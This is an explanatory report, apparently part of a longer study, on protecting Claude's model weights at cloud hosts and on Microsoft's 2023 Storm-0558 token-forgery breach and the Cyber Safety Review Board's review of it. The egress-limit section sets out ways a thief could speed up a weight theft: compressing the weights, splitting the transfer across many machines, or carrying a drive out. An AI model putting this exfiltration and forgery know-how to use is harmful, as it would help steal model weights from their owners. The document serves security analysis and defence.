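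The exit terms may weaken Anthropic's bargaining position if a host's security fails. If a flaw in Azure let someone copy Claude's weights, Anthropic could stop using Azure the same day, but it would still owe Microsoft the minimum unless the failure was a serious breach of contract that Microsoft had not remedied. Microsoft could argue that fixing the flaw remedied the breach, even though nobody could get the stolen copy back. The contracts may define a security breach more strictly, but the definitions are not public.

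Anthropic can leave SpaceX more easily. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) gives the earliest departure dates as early April 2027 for one agreement and the end of May for the other. Replacing SpaceX's capacity would be harder than leaving. The same analysis counts $213.8 billion of other commitments that can be terminated or that depend on suppliers' financing, buildings or approvals, and Anthropic expected to spend only $4.3 billion of that by the end of September 2027. Anthropic also spent $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026 because demand had exceeded the capacity in its long-term contracts. A lab that needs chips within weeks has less time to examine a host's security first.

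Anthropic plans to reduce its dependence on competitors through a programme called Anthropic Direct. Outside partners will find the land and power and manage the data centres, and Anthropic will lease the computing equipment. Forlini puts the cost at $125.2 billion over five years. Anthropic would then probably run more of the software that separates jobs and checks logins. Its partners' guards and technicians would still be in the building, so Anthropic would rely on new companies for physical security.

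### The safeguards Anthropic controls

Anthropic sets its security targets through its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023. The versions in force during 2025 required a model with dangerous enough capabilities to have safeguards at a matching AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic first applied ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

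In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, the report it published that day, Anthropic described more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state. Three of them are especially relevant to the weights:

- Two people must authorise access to the weights, a rule much like OpenAI's.
- Employees' computers run only software on an approved list. A malicious program that arrives by email should therefore fail to start.
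- Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. It called these limits preliminary and expected to tighten them.

The weight-security appendices to Anthropic's risk reports of February and August 2026 cover the same kinds of measures. Anthropic has described its approach fairly consistently and has been more open than OpenAI about limits on outgoing traffic. But these are its own descriptions, and outsiders can't tell from them how strict the settings are.

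The measures are strongest against someone who gains access through Anthropic's staff or accounts. A host's engineer who tampers with the machine might bypass the approval system, because that system governs requests made through Anthropic's software. The 2025 policy covered this situation in general terms by requiring Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. Anthropic did not publish the documentation for each host, which would also be useful to an attacker.

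### How a limit on outgoing traffic works

A traffic limit can prevent a quick theft of Claude's weights while still letting its answers through. This is possible because an answer is a few kilobytes of text, while the weights may be hundreds of millions of times larger.

The time needed to copy a file is

t = 8S / B

where t is the time in seconds, S is the size of the file in bytes and B is the limit in bits per second. The 8 is there because a byte contains eight bits. A hypothetical file of 1 terabyte, or 10¹² bytes, contains 8 × 10¹² bits. At 10 megabits per second, or 10⁷ bits per second, it takes 800,000 seconds to send, a little over nine days.

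| Limit on outgoing traffic | Time to send 1 terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

The delay helps only if someone notices the theft before it finishes. If a security team needs up to 30 days to spot an intruder, the limit for this file can be at most about 3 megabits per second. A thief might use only a tenth of the permitted traffic to avoid attention. At a limit of 10 megabits per second, the theft would then take about three months, by which time Anthropic might have caught the thief or released a better model.

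A thief can also shorten the transfer by shrinking the file. Storing each weight with a quarter as many bits cuts the transfer from nine days to a little over two, though the model usually loses some quality. If the limit applies to each machine separately, a thief who controls 100 machines can send a different part of the full-size file from each and finish in about 2.2 hours. The limit therefore has to apply to the total data leaving the protected area.

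The limit also covers only the routes where someone has imposed it. Anthropic needs fast connections to move new models between clouds, and each of those connections needs an exception and some other protection. A technician could bypass the network by copying the weights onto a drive and carrying it out, since a drive that holds several terabytes fits in a pocket. The limit doesn't cover the host's own network either, and Anthropic can't monitor that network.

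### The change of May 2025

Anthropic revised its policy on 14 May 2025, eight days before it announced the ASL-3 protections. The standard still required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers it had to withstand included criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, internal employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. This range is close to the one in RAND's SL3.

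Anthropic excluded state programmes that target it specifically, along with about ten non-state groups that have comparable resources and can exploit previously unknown flaws. In the May revision it also excluded "sophisticated insiders", defined as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. Other insiders remained covered.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, objected within days. Anthropic had called the change minor but had not explained what counted as a system that processes weights. He argued that if the phrase covered every way of working with the weights except through a tightly restricted interface, the change might cover a high proportion of technical staff. He also pointed out that criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account. A company that does not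 defend against its own employees may therefore fail to keep out criminals, as it has promised to do.

Anthropic based its justification on the dangers that ASL-3 was meant to address. It argued that theft of the weights added little to the risk of amateurs making weapons, and that the risks from a model able to do an entry-level researcher's job did not depend on theft. Greenblatt replied that thieves might take a model for commercial reasons and spread it widely, so that amateurs could use it too. ASL-3 also had to be good enough for every model below the next threshold, and such models might be able to speed up AI research considerably.

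Greenblatt suspected from the timing that Anthropic had been unable to meet the old standard. He accepted that it might have complied in other ways, for instance with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep. No evidence has emerged to settle the question. His objection to the definition was better founded, because the wording left the number of excluded people open. He was discussing Anthropic's own employees, and the problem was larger when Oliver Habryka applied the same wording to the hosts' employees.

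### Habryka's argument about the hosts

Habryka, who runs the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, had raised his concern with Anthropic privately a month or two earlier. He published it in November 2025, when Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host Claude. His argument ran as follows:

1. Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, and made no exception for teams at the companies that host its weights.
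2. Amazon and Google offered Claude in many regions, and Microsoft was about to, so the weights were probably in many ordinary data centres.
3. A team with a senior executive's support could get almost unlimited physical access to those machines. It could alter the access logs, or redirect a new copy of the model to a different machine.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights without great difficulty.
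5. Anthropic was therefore probably breaking its own policy.

The first step is a claim about the policy's wording, and the text supports it. The second is a reasonable inference from the public lists of regions, although a host can list a region from which it only passes requests to machines elsewhere.

Most of the technical disagreement was about the fourth step. Habryka cited Anthropic's paper on running models in encrypted memory, which describes protections that data centres did not yet have as standard. He took this as a sign that Anthropic's hosts lacked them too. Another participant replied that physical access to a machine does not necessarily give access to its data, since a well-built cloud prevents even its most senior engineers from reading a customer's data, and gave AWS's design as an example.

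Habryka answered that people with unrestricted physical access to hardware have a long history of defeating its protections. He thought a mildly sophisticated team could recover unencrypted weights from a typical rack running Claude. Both points can be true, because a design that stops a technician from logging in may still fail against a team that can open the machine, attach equipment to it and work undisturbed for days. The outcome depends on the hardware, and nobody in the exchange presented a test on machines that run Claude.

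Habryka suspected that Microsoft's data centres were less secure than Amazon's or Google's, which would let a wider range of attackers reach the weights there, but he wrote that he was not confident of this. He objected that a safety policy has little value if its wording does not bind the company that wrote it, though he did not consider Anthropic's choice of hosts particularly reckless.

### Who counts as an insider

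Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections everywhere it deployed its models, with no exceptions for the clouds of Amazon, Google or Microsoft. He said he could not discuss particular partnerships.

Habryka asked whether this meant that no host could extract the weights even with its executives' support. According to Habryka, Clinton answered that the exclusion of sophisticated insiders in May addressed the concern. Clinton's two replies are compatible, but together they commit Anthropic to less than the first seems to. Anthropic can apply the same standard everywhere without defending against a host's staff if the standard does not require that defense.

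Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, also said that Habryka's scenario was outside the policy's scope. He doubted that Amazon, Google or Microsoft had teams whose job was to steal from business partners. He read "insider" to include people at partner companies, and cited the definition used by the US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which is not limited to a company's own employees. He argued that people with authorised access are hard to defend against wherever they work, and that a company already has its own reasons to vet them and keep their number small.

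Habryka found that reading unnatural. He had asked between 5 and 15 people, many with some background in security, and they had taken "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. The policy's structure also supports his view, since its list of attackers refers to "internal employees" and it has separate provisions for suppliers and for partners' environments. RAND likewise gave company employees as its example of insiders. But in security the term often includes contractors and suppliers with authorised access, which gives Karnofsky's reading some support.

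The difference affects how many people Anthropic had left out. Habryka and others had assumed that 50 to 100 people had access to the relevant systems. He estimated that the number would be 2,000 to 3,000 if the hosts' staff counted. Karnofsky disputed the larger number. He expected fewer people outside Anthropic than inside it to fall under the definition, and did not think that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to weights.

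Habryka was counting people who could access the machines, because the policy's definition refers to systems that process weights, while Karnofsky was counting people with permission to access the weights themselves. Karnofsky then acknowledged that the policy did not say this, and that even after asking colleagues he was unsure why it was worded that way.

| Reading of "sophisticated insider" | Estimated number | Must Anthropic withstand a host's technician who can reach the machine but has no permission to access weights? |
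|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own staff with access to the systems | 50 to 100 (Habryka) | Yes |
| Anyone with access to the systems, including hosts' staff | 2,000 to 3,000 (Habryka) | No |
| Anyone authorised to access the weights, at Anthropic or a partner | No figure; fewer outside Anthropic than inside (Karnofsky) | Yes |

Karnofsky's clarification changed the dispute considerably. He confirmed that he counts an Amazon technician who can touch the machine but has no permission to access the weights among the attackers Anthropic promised to stop. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against such people, but he said that the judgment was not his to make and that he did not know all the details of how Anthropic had checked its partners' controls.

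Habryka thought Anthropic was unlikely to be so well protected, and did not see how to take the matter further. By then he estimated that hundreds of people, or perhaps only tens, had both the opportunity and a motive to take the weights, depending on whom Anthropic had authorised. It had surprised him that anyone at a host might have authorised access. Karnofsky also pointed out that a theft by someone outside the standard's scope would still be a security incident for Anthropic. Leaving an attacker out of the standard means only that the company does not promise to stop them.

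The exchange established that Anthropic does not have a weaker standard for cloud hosts, at least on paper. It also showed that the policy's definition was badly worded, since an Anthropic employee who worked on the policy could not explain it. If Karnofsky's reading is right, most of the hosts' employees were never excluded. The exchange did not settle whether Anthropic could in fact stop them, which matters far more for the security of the weights than the policy's wording. Habryka was about 75 per cent confident that a neutral judge would prefer his interpretation, but they never appointed one.

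It remains unclear whether the policy covers a theft ordered by a host's executives. Karnofsky first said that it did not, but later said that it covered the partner employees who would have to carry out such a theft. The two statements are consistent only if those employees have authorised access to the weights, or if an executive's backing makes an ordinary technician a different kind of attacker. The policy's definition includes neither condition.

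### Would a host try it?

Habryka thought that a theft by a host was unlikely but possible. He guessed that there was about a 50 per cent chance that at least one of Google, Amazon and Microsoft had an espionage team capable of it, and about a 6 per cent chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. He offered no detailed model for either estimate.

That year has passed without any public evidence of an attempt. We can learn little from this, because a 6 per cent forecast implies a 94 per cent chance that nothing happens, and a successful theft might stay secret.

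Max Hodak, a technology entrepreneur, told Habryka that being caught would cost Microsoft far more than it could gain. Habryka replied with a hypothetical case in which 30 per cent of a company's market value depends on having the best model, stealing a rival's weights raises its chance of having the best model by 10 percentage points, and the chance of being caught is 10 per cent. The expected gain is 0.30 × 0.10, or 3 per cent of the company's value. The expected loss is 10 per cent of whatever the company would lose if caught, so in purely financial terms the theft pays if being caught would wipe out less than 30 per cent of its value.

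The result depends heavily on the chance of being caught. If that chance is 30 per cent instead of 10, the theft pays only when exposure would cost the company less than a tenth of its value. Many people would have to know about the theft, from the technicians to the researchers using the results, and any of them could report it. It would also be a serious crime, as Hodak noted. The risk of prison gives executives a reason to refuse, apart from any effect on the share price. Habryka replied that Volkswagen's managers had cheated on emissions tests despite similar risks.

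A theft ordered by a host's management is probably among the less likely ways for Anthropic to lose its weights. It has received more attention than the possibility that a state recruits or hacks one of the host's engineers, which needs no approval from the host and does not depend on its share price. Anthropic's 2025 policy did not promise protection against such an operation if the state was targeting Anthropic specifically. But the policy would have covered a criminal group that took over the same engineer's account, so keeping the promise depended partly on the host's internal controls, whichever definition of "insider" was right.

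### What became of the commitment

Karnofsky said during the exchange that he would press for the next version of the policy to clarify the point. He also said he had come to doubt whether the policy should contain so much detail, because it is hard to know in advance which measures will reduce risk most.

Anthropic seems to have acted more on the doubt than on the request for clarity. In version 3.0, adopted in February 2026, it separated what it would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do. It also began issuing regular risk reports, in which it describes its safeguards and assesses the remaining danger. Neither that version nor the revisions up to 3.4 appear to settle whether a host's technician is an insider. Instead, Anthropic appears to have moved away from promising to withstand a fixed list of attackers, the kind of commitment that raised the question.

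One argument for the new approach is that a risk report can explain how safe the weights are in practice, and Anthropic can update it when it adds a host or finds a weakness. Another is that a fixed list can push a company to spend money on an unlikely attacker just because that attacker is on the list. But a risk report gives outsiders less to hold Anthropic to. Habryka could compare the 2025 standard with the facts and accuse Anthropic of falling short, whereas a reader of a risk report can mostly only judge whether its reasoning is convincing.

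If the old list no longer binds Anthropic, Habryka's accusation applies only to the period before the change. The hosts still have physical access to the machines, and so now does SpaceX, which rents computers to Anthropic while developing a competing model. Anthropic could say whether it expects to stop attacks by each host's technicians and whether an outside expert has tested that claim. This would answer much of the original question without revealing anything useful to a thief.

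## Storm-0558 and the Cyber Safety Review Board's verdict on Microsoft

In May and June 2023, a group of Chinese spies that Microsoft called Storm-0558 forged Microsoft login tokens and used them to read the email of senior American officials. The victims' own passwords and settings made no difference, so the failure was clearly Microsoft's. It is the best documented failure of its kind at any large cloud company.

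Most of what outsiders know about the intrusion comes from the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board was a US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) panel that studied major hacks, with members from government and private companies. It spent about seven months on the case and questioned 20 organisations, including Microsoft, its main competitors and several victims.

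### What the stolen key could do

After checking someone's login, the identity service issues a token that names the user and signs it with a private key. Each application, such as email, checks the signature against the matching public key and lets the user in without asking for the password again.

Anyone who holds the private key can therefore write a token naming any user, sign it and present it to the application. Microsoft (2023) called this token forgery. The forger never visits the login page, so requiring a second proof of identity doesn't stop them. They can also make the tokens on their own computer, which leaves no record in the customer's account of the tokens being issued.

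Microsoft kept separate signing keys for consumer accounts, such as those on Outlook.com, and for business and government accounts. Storm-0558 had a consumer key that Microsoft created in 2016. That key should have stopped working by 2023, and it should never have given access to government mailboxes.

The key still worked because Microsoft had stopped replacing its consumer keys. *Compromised Microsoft Key*, an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, found that the key's certificate had expired on 4 April 2021. Microsoft had planned to retire the key that March but postponed this when it had difficulty strengthening the consumer system. Its business system replaced keys automatically, but employees replaced consumer keys by hand. After a manual replacement led to a major outage in 2021, Microsoft suspended manual replacement entirely. It had no alert to warn employees about old keys.

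The key worked on government mailboxes because of a programming mistake. In September 2018 Microsoft began publishing its consumer and business public keys in a single list, for applications that served both kinds of customer. An application using the list had to check that a token's signature was genuine and that this type of key was allowed to sign for this type of account. Microsoft documented both checks, but the library it gave developers performed only the signature check. According to Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), its email developers switched to the shared list in 2022 and wrongly assumed that the library performed both checks. From then on, the email system would accept a consumer key's signature on a token for a government employee.

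A further flaw let the intruders exchange one token for a fresh one, so that they could stay in a mailbox.

Microsoft suspects that Storm-0558 took the key in 2021. If so, the group held it for months before the email team's change made it far more valuable, and replacing keys regularly would have made the stolen one useless by then, even though nobody had noticed the theft.

### Six weeks in the mailboxes

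The earliest access Microsoft found was on 15 May 2023. The intrusion may have begun earlier, since Microsoft's standard logs went back only 30 days.

Together, the key and the programming mistake let Storm-0558 open essentially any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations. It broke into 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, Congressman Don Bacon and Nicholas Burns, the ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, where investigators eventually identified 13 affected accounts. Several belonged to people preparing Secretary of State Antony Blinken's visit to Beijing that June. Outside the United States, the victims included four government bodies, four educational institutions and three private organisations.

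Microsoft believed that the group limited its targets to avoid detection. The number of victims therefore reflects what the spies wanted to read and how much risk they would take, and is a poor measure of how much the key could have let them access.

The State Department noticed something odd on 15 June and contacted Microsoft the next day. For the next ten days, Microsoft wrongly assumed that the intruders had stolen genuine tokens, probably with malicious software on the victims' devices. On Microsoft's advice, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent the first two days of its own investigation collecting those devices, which turned out to be unrelated to the intrusion.

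On 26 June Microsoft's analysts realised that the tokens did not match any that its identity service had issued. By the end of the next day they were confident that someone was forging tokens with a stolen key. Microsoft reports that it blocked the key in its web email service on 27 June and finished replacing it on 29 June. The Cyber Safety Review Board says Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June. Microsoft's dates are more likely to be right, because the Board also says that Microsoft did not yet know on 24 June that anyone was using the key.

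### Why the State Department noticed first

The State Department caught the intrusion with an alert that its security team had written and named "Big Yellow Taxi". The alert used a log called MailItemsAccessed, which records each time a program opens an email. The team had worked out which programs normally opened the department's emails, and the alert went off when any other program did. It had given false alarms before, and this activity could have been innocent, but the analysts investigated it.

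The log came only with Microsoft's most expensive government licence, G5, which few if any of the other victims had bought. A week after the State Department's discovery, Microsoft told the Commerce Department that it was also a victim. Microsoft then switched on the extra logging for the department, but could not supply earlier records because it had never collected them. It initially told the department that the intruders had taken data on 21 June, but audit logs it provided later showed that the intrusion had begun on 6 June. The British victims also lacked the log, so the National Cyber Security Centre could not verify what Microsoft told it about earlier activity.

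The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) imitated the intruders' method of downloading email and concluded that the intruders must have left entries in the MailItemsAccessed log. Any customer that had paid for the log therefore had access to the evidence, though a smaller organisation would have struggled to analyse so much data.

A customer can sometimes see the effects of a provider-side failure in its own data, but it is much less likely to see the cause. The State Department's alert showed that an unusual program was opening mailboxes, but the department could not have learned without Microsoft that the program had a forged token. It also could not have found the other victims, most of whom only Microsoft could identify.

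Microsoft found the forged tokens quickly once it knew what to look for. None of its systems still signed tokens with the 2016 key, so any new token carrying that signature was a forgery. Microsoft could have set an alert for such tokens long before June 2023. Instead, it learned of the attack from a customer that had paid extra to see a small part of the activity Microsoft could already see.

Microsoft responded to criticism of its fees by promising customers on its standard plan the email-access log and more than 30 other logs. CRN's *Microsoft Cloud Breach* reports that the company also doubled the default period for keeping those customers' logs, from 90 days to 180.

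Notifying the victims also went badly. Congressman Bacon thought Microsoft's email about his password looked fraudulent, and learned of the intrusion from the FBI a month later. Others ignored the warnings, thinking they were spam.

### The theft that Microsoft could not explain

Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about how Storm-0558 had obtained the key and assigned a team to each one. The hypotheses included a dishonest employee and a quantum computer able to break the encryption.

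On 6 September 2023, Microsoft announced that the investigation was over and published a detailed explanation. It wrote that the system that signed consumer tokens had crashed in April 2021 and saved a copy of its memory, known as a crash dump. The software should have removed the key from that copy, but a timing error left it in. Employees then moved the file from the isolated signing environment to a debugging system on the company's ordinary network, where Microsoft's scanning tools failed to spot the key. Storm-0558 later took over an engineer's account that could reach the debugging system. Microsoft had no logs showing the theft, but called this the "most probable mechanism".

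Much of the explanation was wrong or unsupported. Microsoft added a correction to the top of the same web page on 12 March 2024.

| Point | September 2023 | March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The crash dump | It contained the key | Microsoft had not found a crash dump containing the key |
| The timing error | It left the key in the file | It affected only whether the file could leave the signing environment |
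| Moving the file | Standard procedure | Not prohibited at the time, so it could have happened |
| How the key got out | Probably in the crash dump, through the engineer's account | Probably through some operational error and the engineer's account |

In November 2023, Microsoft told the Cyber Safety Review Board that it had realised soon after publishing its September post that the post was inaccurate. It considered the errors "not material" and had not decided when to correct them. The Board disagreed and kept asking about a correction. Customers who read the post would reasonably have concluded that Microsoft had found and closed the security hole, but Microsoft did not know where the hole was.

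Storm-0558 did compromise a Microsoft engineer's account. The engineer came from Affirmed Networks, a networking company Microsoft bought in 2020, and the group had apparently broken into the engineer's device before the purchase. Microsoft gave the engineer a company login without noticing the break-in. Between April and August 2021, the intruders used that access to get into Microsoft's corporate network, where they looked for documents about identity systems and the management of Azure. Microsoft has no direct evidence connecting the 2021 intrusion to the 2023 one, but it thinks they are connected, mainly because it knows of no other time that the group got into its network.

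By the end of the Board's review, Microsoft still did not know how or when the group took the key, and no later public finding appears to have settled this. The Board also left open whether the group had taken other keys. Storm-0558 went back to phishing, or tricking people into giving up their logins, almost as soon as Microsoft blocked the key, which suggests it had no other key ready to use. Microsoft also replaced its other consumer and business signing keys, but if the original weakness remained, someone could have used it to steal the new ones.

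### What the Board found

In a report published in April 2024, the Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul.

The Board's best-supported finding was that Microsoft made avoidable errors. The 2016 key would not have worked in 2023 if Microsoft had kept replacing consumer keys by hand, finished automating the process or set an alarm for old keys. If the email system had rejected consumer keys, Storm-0558 could still have read personal accounts, but not those of the State Department or any other organisation. These conclusions are hard to dispute because they follow from how the attack worked, and most of the facts came from Microsoft.

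The Board also criticised Microsoft for failing to detect the theft or the forgeries itself. Some cloud providers add secret data to their tokens so that they can recognise forgeries. A similar check might have exposed Storm-0558's tokens on first use, though the Board accepted that a skilled forger could learn to copy the data. Microsoft also lacked the old logs that might have shown how the key left its systems, and had failed to detect the compromised device before letting it onto the network.

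The finding about culture required more judgement. The Board based it on the errors above, the uncorrected blog post and a comparison with other providers. It also cited a Russian intrusion into Microsoft's corporate email, disclosed in January 2024, although that case was outside its review. It also listed the number of people and governments that depend on Microsoft, which is a good reason to expect more of the company but is not evidence about how its employees behave.

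The best evidence for a cultural problem is probably Microsoft's decision to stop replacing keys. After replacing them caused an outage, the company stopped for two years without putting anything in the practice's place. Customers would have noticed another outage immediately but had no way of noticing an old key. The Board contrasted such choices with a 2002 email in which Bill Gates told all of Microsoft's staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with adding features.

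### How Google, Amazon and Oracle handled keys

The Board asked the other large American cloud providers how they protected logins and found that they had defences Microsoft lacked against this type of attack. The last column below follows from the designs the companies described.

| Provider | How it handled keys and tokens | What this would mean for a thief with one key |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, in 2023 | One key could sign for every consumer account and, because of the mistake, for organisations too. A token worked for whoever held it | The thief could open almost any mailbox |
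| Google | It recorded most tokens in a database when it issued them, replaced keys automatically where it could, and shortened the life of tokens it did not record | A forged token would fail if it was of the recorded kind. For other tokens, the key would be useful for less time |
| AWS | Each user or role had its own secret, from which AWS's system derived narrower keys to sign individual requests | The thief could act only within the limits of that user's or role's key. Copying a signed request would allow only the same action again |
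| Oracle | Each customer had its own pair of keys for signing requests | The thief could attack only one customer |

Google's database check works because a forger can produce a valid signature but cannot add an entry to Google's records. The Board acknowledged that a provider cannot use this check when an outside company's service relies on the provider's logins, since that service has no access to the database.

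AWS and Oracle limited the damage a stolen key could do by not using a single key that worked for every customer. This takes more work, because the provider has to create, store and replace many more keys, but a thief who wants to attack a thousand customers needs a thousand keys.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The Board relied on what Google, AWS and Oracle told it in meetings, and does not appear to have tested their systems. It also examined Microsoft after a major breach, when investigators had spent months looking for its mistakes, whereas it picked out the better features of each competitor. Google had rebuilt its identity system after Chinese hackers broke into the company in 2009, in a campaign known as Operation Aurora. Microsoft had the same warning, 14 years before its own intrusion, but did less in response. Google's threat researchers later linked Operation Aurora to at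 least one entity connected with Storm-0558.

Wiz argued that losing a signing key would be catastrophic for any large identity provider, including Google. The Board's evidence supports the claim that the other providers had made this particular attack harder, but it does not show that their clouds were more secure in general.

### The main recommendations

The Board made 25 recommendations. Four were mainly about Microsoft, another 12 applied to all cloud providers, and the rest were largely for the government. The Board wanted Microsoft's chief executive and directors to publish a plan, with dates, for security reform, and to consider delaying new features until the company had made substantial progress.

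For all providers, it listed eight technical measures, each of which at least one large provider already used. They included the following:

- Replace signing keys automatically and often, for example every month, and store them in isolated systems.
- Give customers separate keys, so that one theft does not expose everyone.
- Tie each token to a particular request or session. A thief who copies the token then cannot use it elsewhere.
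- Use the same software library to check tokens in every service. Microsoft had used several, which made the mistake easier to make and slower to fix.
- Show customers in their logs which tokens came from which login.

Several other recommendations would help an AI lab against threats besides forged tokens. The Board asked providers to log all access to customers' business data, including by their own staff, and to give customers those logs free for at least six months. A lab could use these logs to check whether a provider's technician had opened its storage, one of the questions Habryka and Anthropic could not settle. The logs might not show someone copying weights from a machine's memory.

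The Board also wanted providers to keep records of access to each signing key while it was in use and for at least two years afterwards. With such records, Microsoft could have investigated in 2023 the theory that the key was stolen in 2021. The Board said providers should report suspected state intrusions to the government even when no law requires it, correct false statements promptly and publish every flaw they find, including those that customers don't need to fix. At the time, cloud companies often didn't disclose flaws they had repaired themselves.

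The Board also found that the government's existing security requirements did not consistently include good handling of keys and tokens. It recommended special FedRAMP reviews after serious incidents. It also recommended that CISA ask the large providers every year which of the technical measures they used, and publish the answers along with the name of any company that refused to answer. An AI lab choosing a host would have learned more from those answers than from a SOC 2 report, at least about logins.

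### Microsoft's reply, and criticism of the Board

In a cautious first response, quoted in TechTarget's *Cyber Safety Review Board slams Microsoft security failures* (2024), Microsoft thanked the Board, said that no organisation is immune to a well-resourced attacker, and cited the Secure Future Initiative, the reform programme it had begun in November 2023. It promised to review the report for further recommendations but did not say whether it accepted the findings.

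Two months later Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, went much further in his written testimony to Congress, *Microsoft’s work to strengthen cybersecurity protection* (Smith, 2024). He accepted responsibility for every issue in the report, "without equivocation or hesitation", and apologised to those affected. He counted 16 recommendations that applied to Microsoft and said the company was acting on all of them.

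Smith was less accepting of the Board's membership. When a committee member asked about it, he said it was "probably a mistake" to include employees of competitors of the company under review, according to The Record's *Microsoft president tells lawmakers 'red lines' needed for nation-state attacks* (2024). Another member replied that the competitors' employees had taken no part in the Board's report on Microsoft.

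The list of participants supports that reply. Eight of the 12 were government officials. The other four worked for Truist Bank, Verizon, the Center for Internet Security and the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a think tank. None worked for Amazon, Google or Oracle, though those companies supplied the evidence against which the Board measured Microsoft.

Andrew Garbarino, a Republican congressman who then chaired the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, made a broader complaint in March 2025. In a letter quoted in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairman Garbarino Urges Trump Administration to Examine Cyber Safety Review Board’s Efficacy* (2025), he argued that part-time Board members with jobs in the industry could not be independent. The government had published no criteria for appointing members and did not explain when they stepped aside. A company might also be reluctant to share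 information with a panel that included its competitors. Garbarino therefore opposed giving the Board the power to compel evidence until it had dealt with conflicts of interest.

He also objected to how the Board chose its cases. President Biden had created the Board after the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian spies reached government networks through a software supplier. Biden had directed it to study that hack, but it never did.

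These are reasonable criticisms of how the government set up the Board, but they do little to weaken its main findings about Microsoft. The company cooperated fully, provided most of the facts and later accepted them. The objection applies more strongly to the Board's comparison of Microsoft with other providers, since those providers gained from looking better than Microsoft.

Senator Ron Wyden, who had asked for the investigation, also blamed the government because, in his view, federal agencies had given Microsoft billions of dollars in contracts without requiring minimum security standards. Claims Journal (2024) quotes his call for such standards, with independent audits and penalties for executives.

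### What happened to the Board

DHS dismissed all members of its advisory boards in January 2025, in the first days of Donald Trump's second term. Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025) lists the Cyber Safety Review Board among the affected boards, along with one on AI safety and security. DHS described the dismissals as a way to save money. The Cyber Safety Review Board had been investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign against American telephone companies, and its review ended unfinished.

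The department's deputy secretary, Troy Edgar, told senators in February 2025 that it would re-establish the Board "at the right time", Cybersecurity Dive reported. In May, four Democratic senators asked the department to do so immediately, according to *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity* (2025), from Sen. Mark Warner's office.

By December 2026 DHS had announced no new members, and nothing had replaced the Board. Congress had two proposals before it:

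- Senator Ed Markey proposed an independent board in September 2026, with power to compel evidence. Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, reports that it would also investigate failures of oversight at companies such as OpenAI.
- Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act on 17 November. It would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board within CISA.

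*Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) connects the November bill with a series of large technology outages that month. Both bills were still in committee and will lapse if Congress does not pass them by 3 January 2027 (Hanson, 2026, *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*).

One of the November outages disrupted Microsoft's email worldwide for most of a day. Microsoft investigated it and published an explanation, blaming a defect it had introduced in July, a surge in traffic and servers that were already out of service. That explanation may well be correct, but Microsoft corrected its crash-dump explanation of 2023 only after repeated questions from the Board. The old Board never reviewed an accidental outage, so it might not have reviewed this one.

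There were also few senior officials to do the questioning. Rosenzweig (2026) pointed out in *Quo iisti CSRB?* on 20 November that the United States had no National Cyber Director and that CISA had been without a leader since January 2025.

If a state stole a cloud provider's signing key today, the provider would probably investigate the theft itself. CISA and the FBI could still help the victims, and a large customer such as OpenAI might have a contractual right to some answers. But no standing body would be responsible for publishing what went wrong. Even the old Board could not force a company to hand over documents, so a provider less willing to cooperate than Microsoft could have left it with very little to report.

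### What a forged login could do to an AI lab

No public source shows that Storm-0558 reached model weights or the Azure machines that run customers' software. Microsoft found that the intruders only read and copied email, and that they never had its business signing keys. The Board named no AI lab as a victim, though it identified only some of the affected organisations. Anthropic did not yet use Azure in 2023, so for Claude the case matters mainly as evidence about a host Anthropic chose later.

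Wiz examined which applications trusted the key and concluded that, besides email, it could have worked for SharePoint, OneDrive, Teams and many outside companies' applications that let people log in with a personal Microsoft account. Microsoft told CRN that these were "hypothetical attack scenarios" that it had not seen in practice. That did not contradict Wiz, which was describing what the key made possible rather than what the intruders did. The Board later confirmed, partly from information Microsoft had given it, that the key could have opened other applications.

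Microsoft's confidence that nothing else happened is easier to accept for its own services than for its customers' applications. Microsoft could search its own records for the key's distinctive signature, but many customers could not, because their applications did not record which key had signed a token.

The 2016 key would probably not have given access to a lab's internal research tools. A lab would normally set up such tools for its own staff only, and Wiz found that applications built for the staff of a single organisation were not exposed. Wiz also did not show that the key worked on Azure's storage or computing services.

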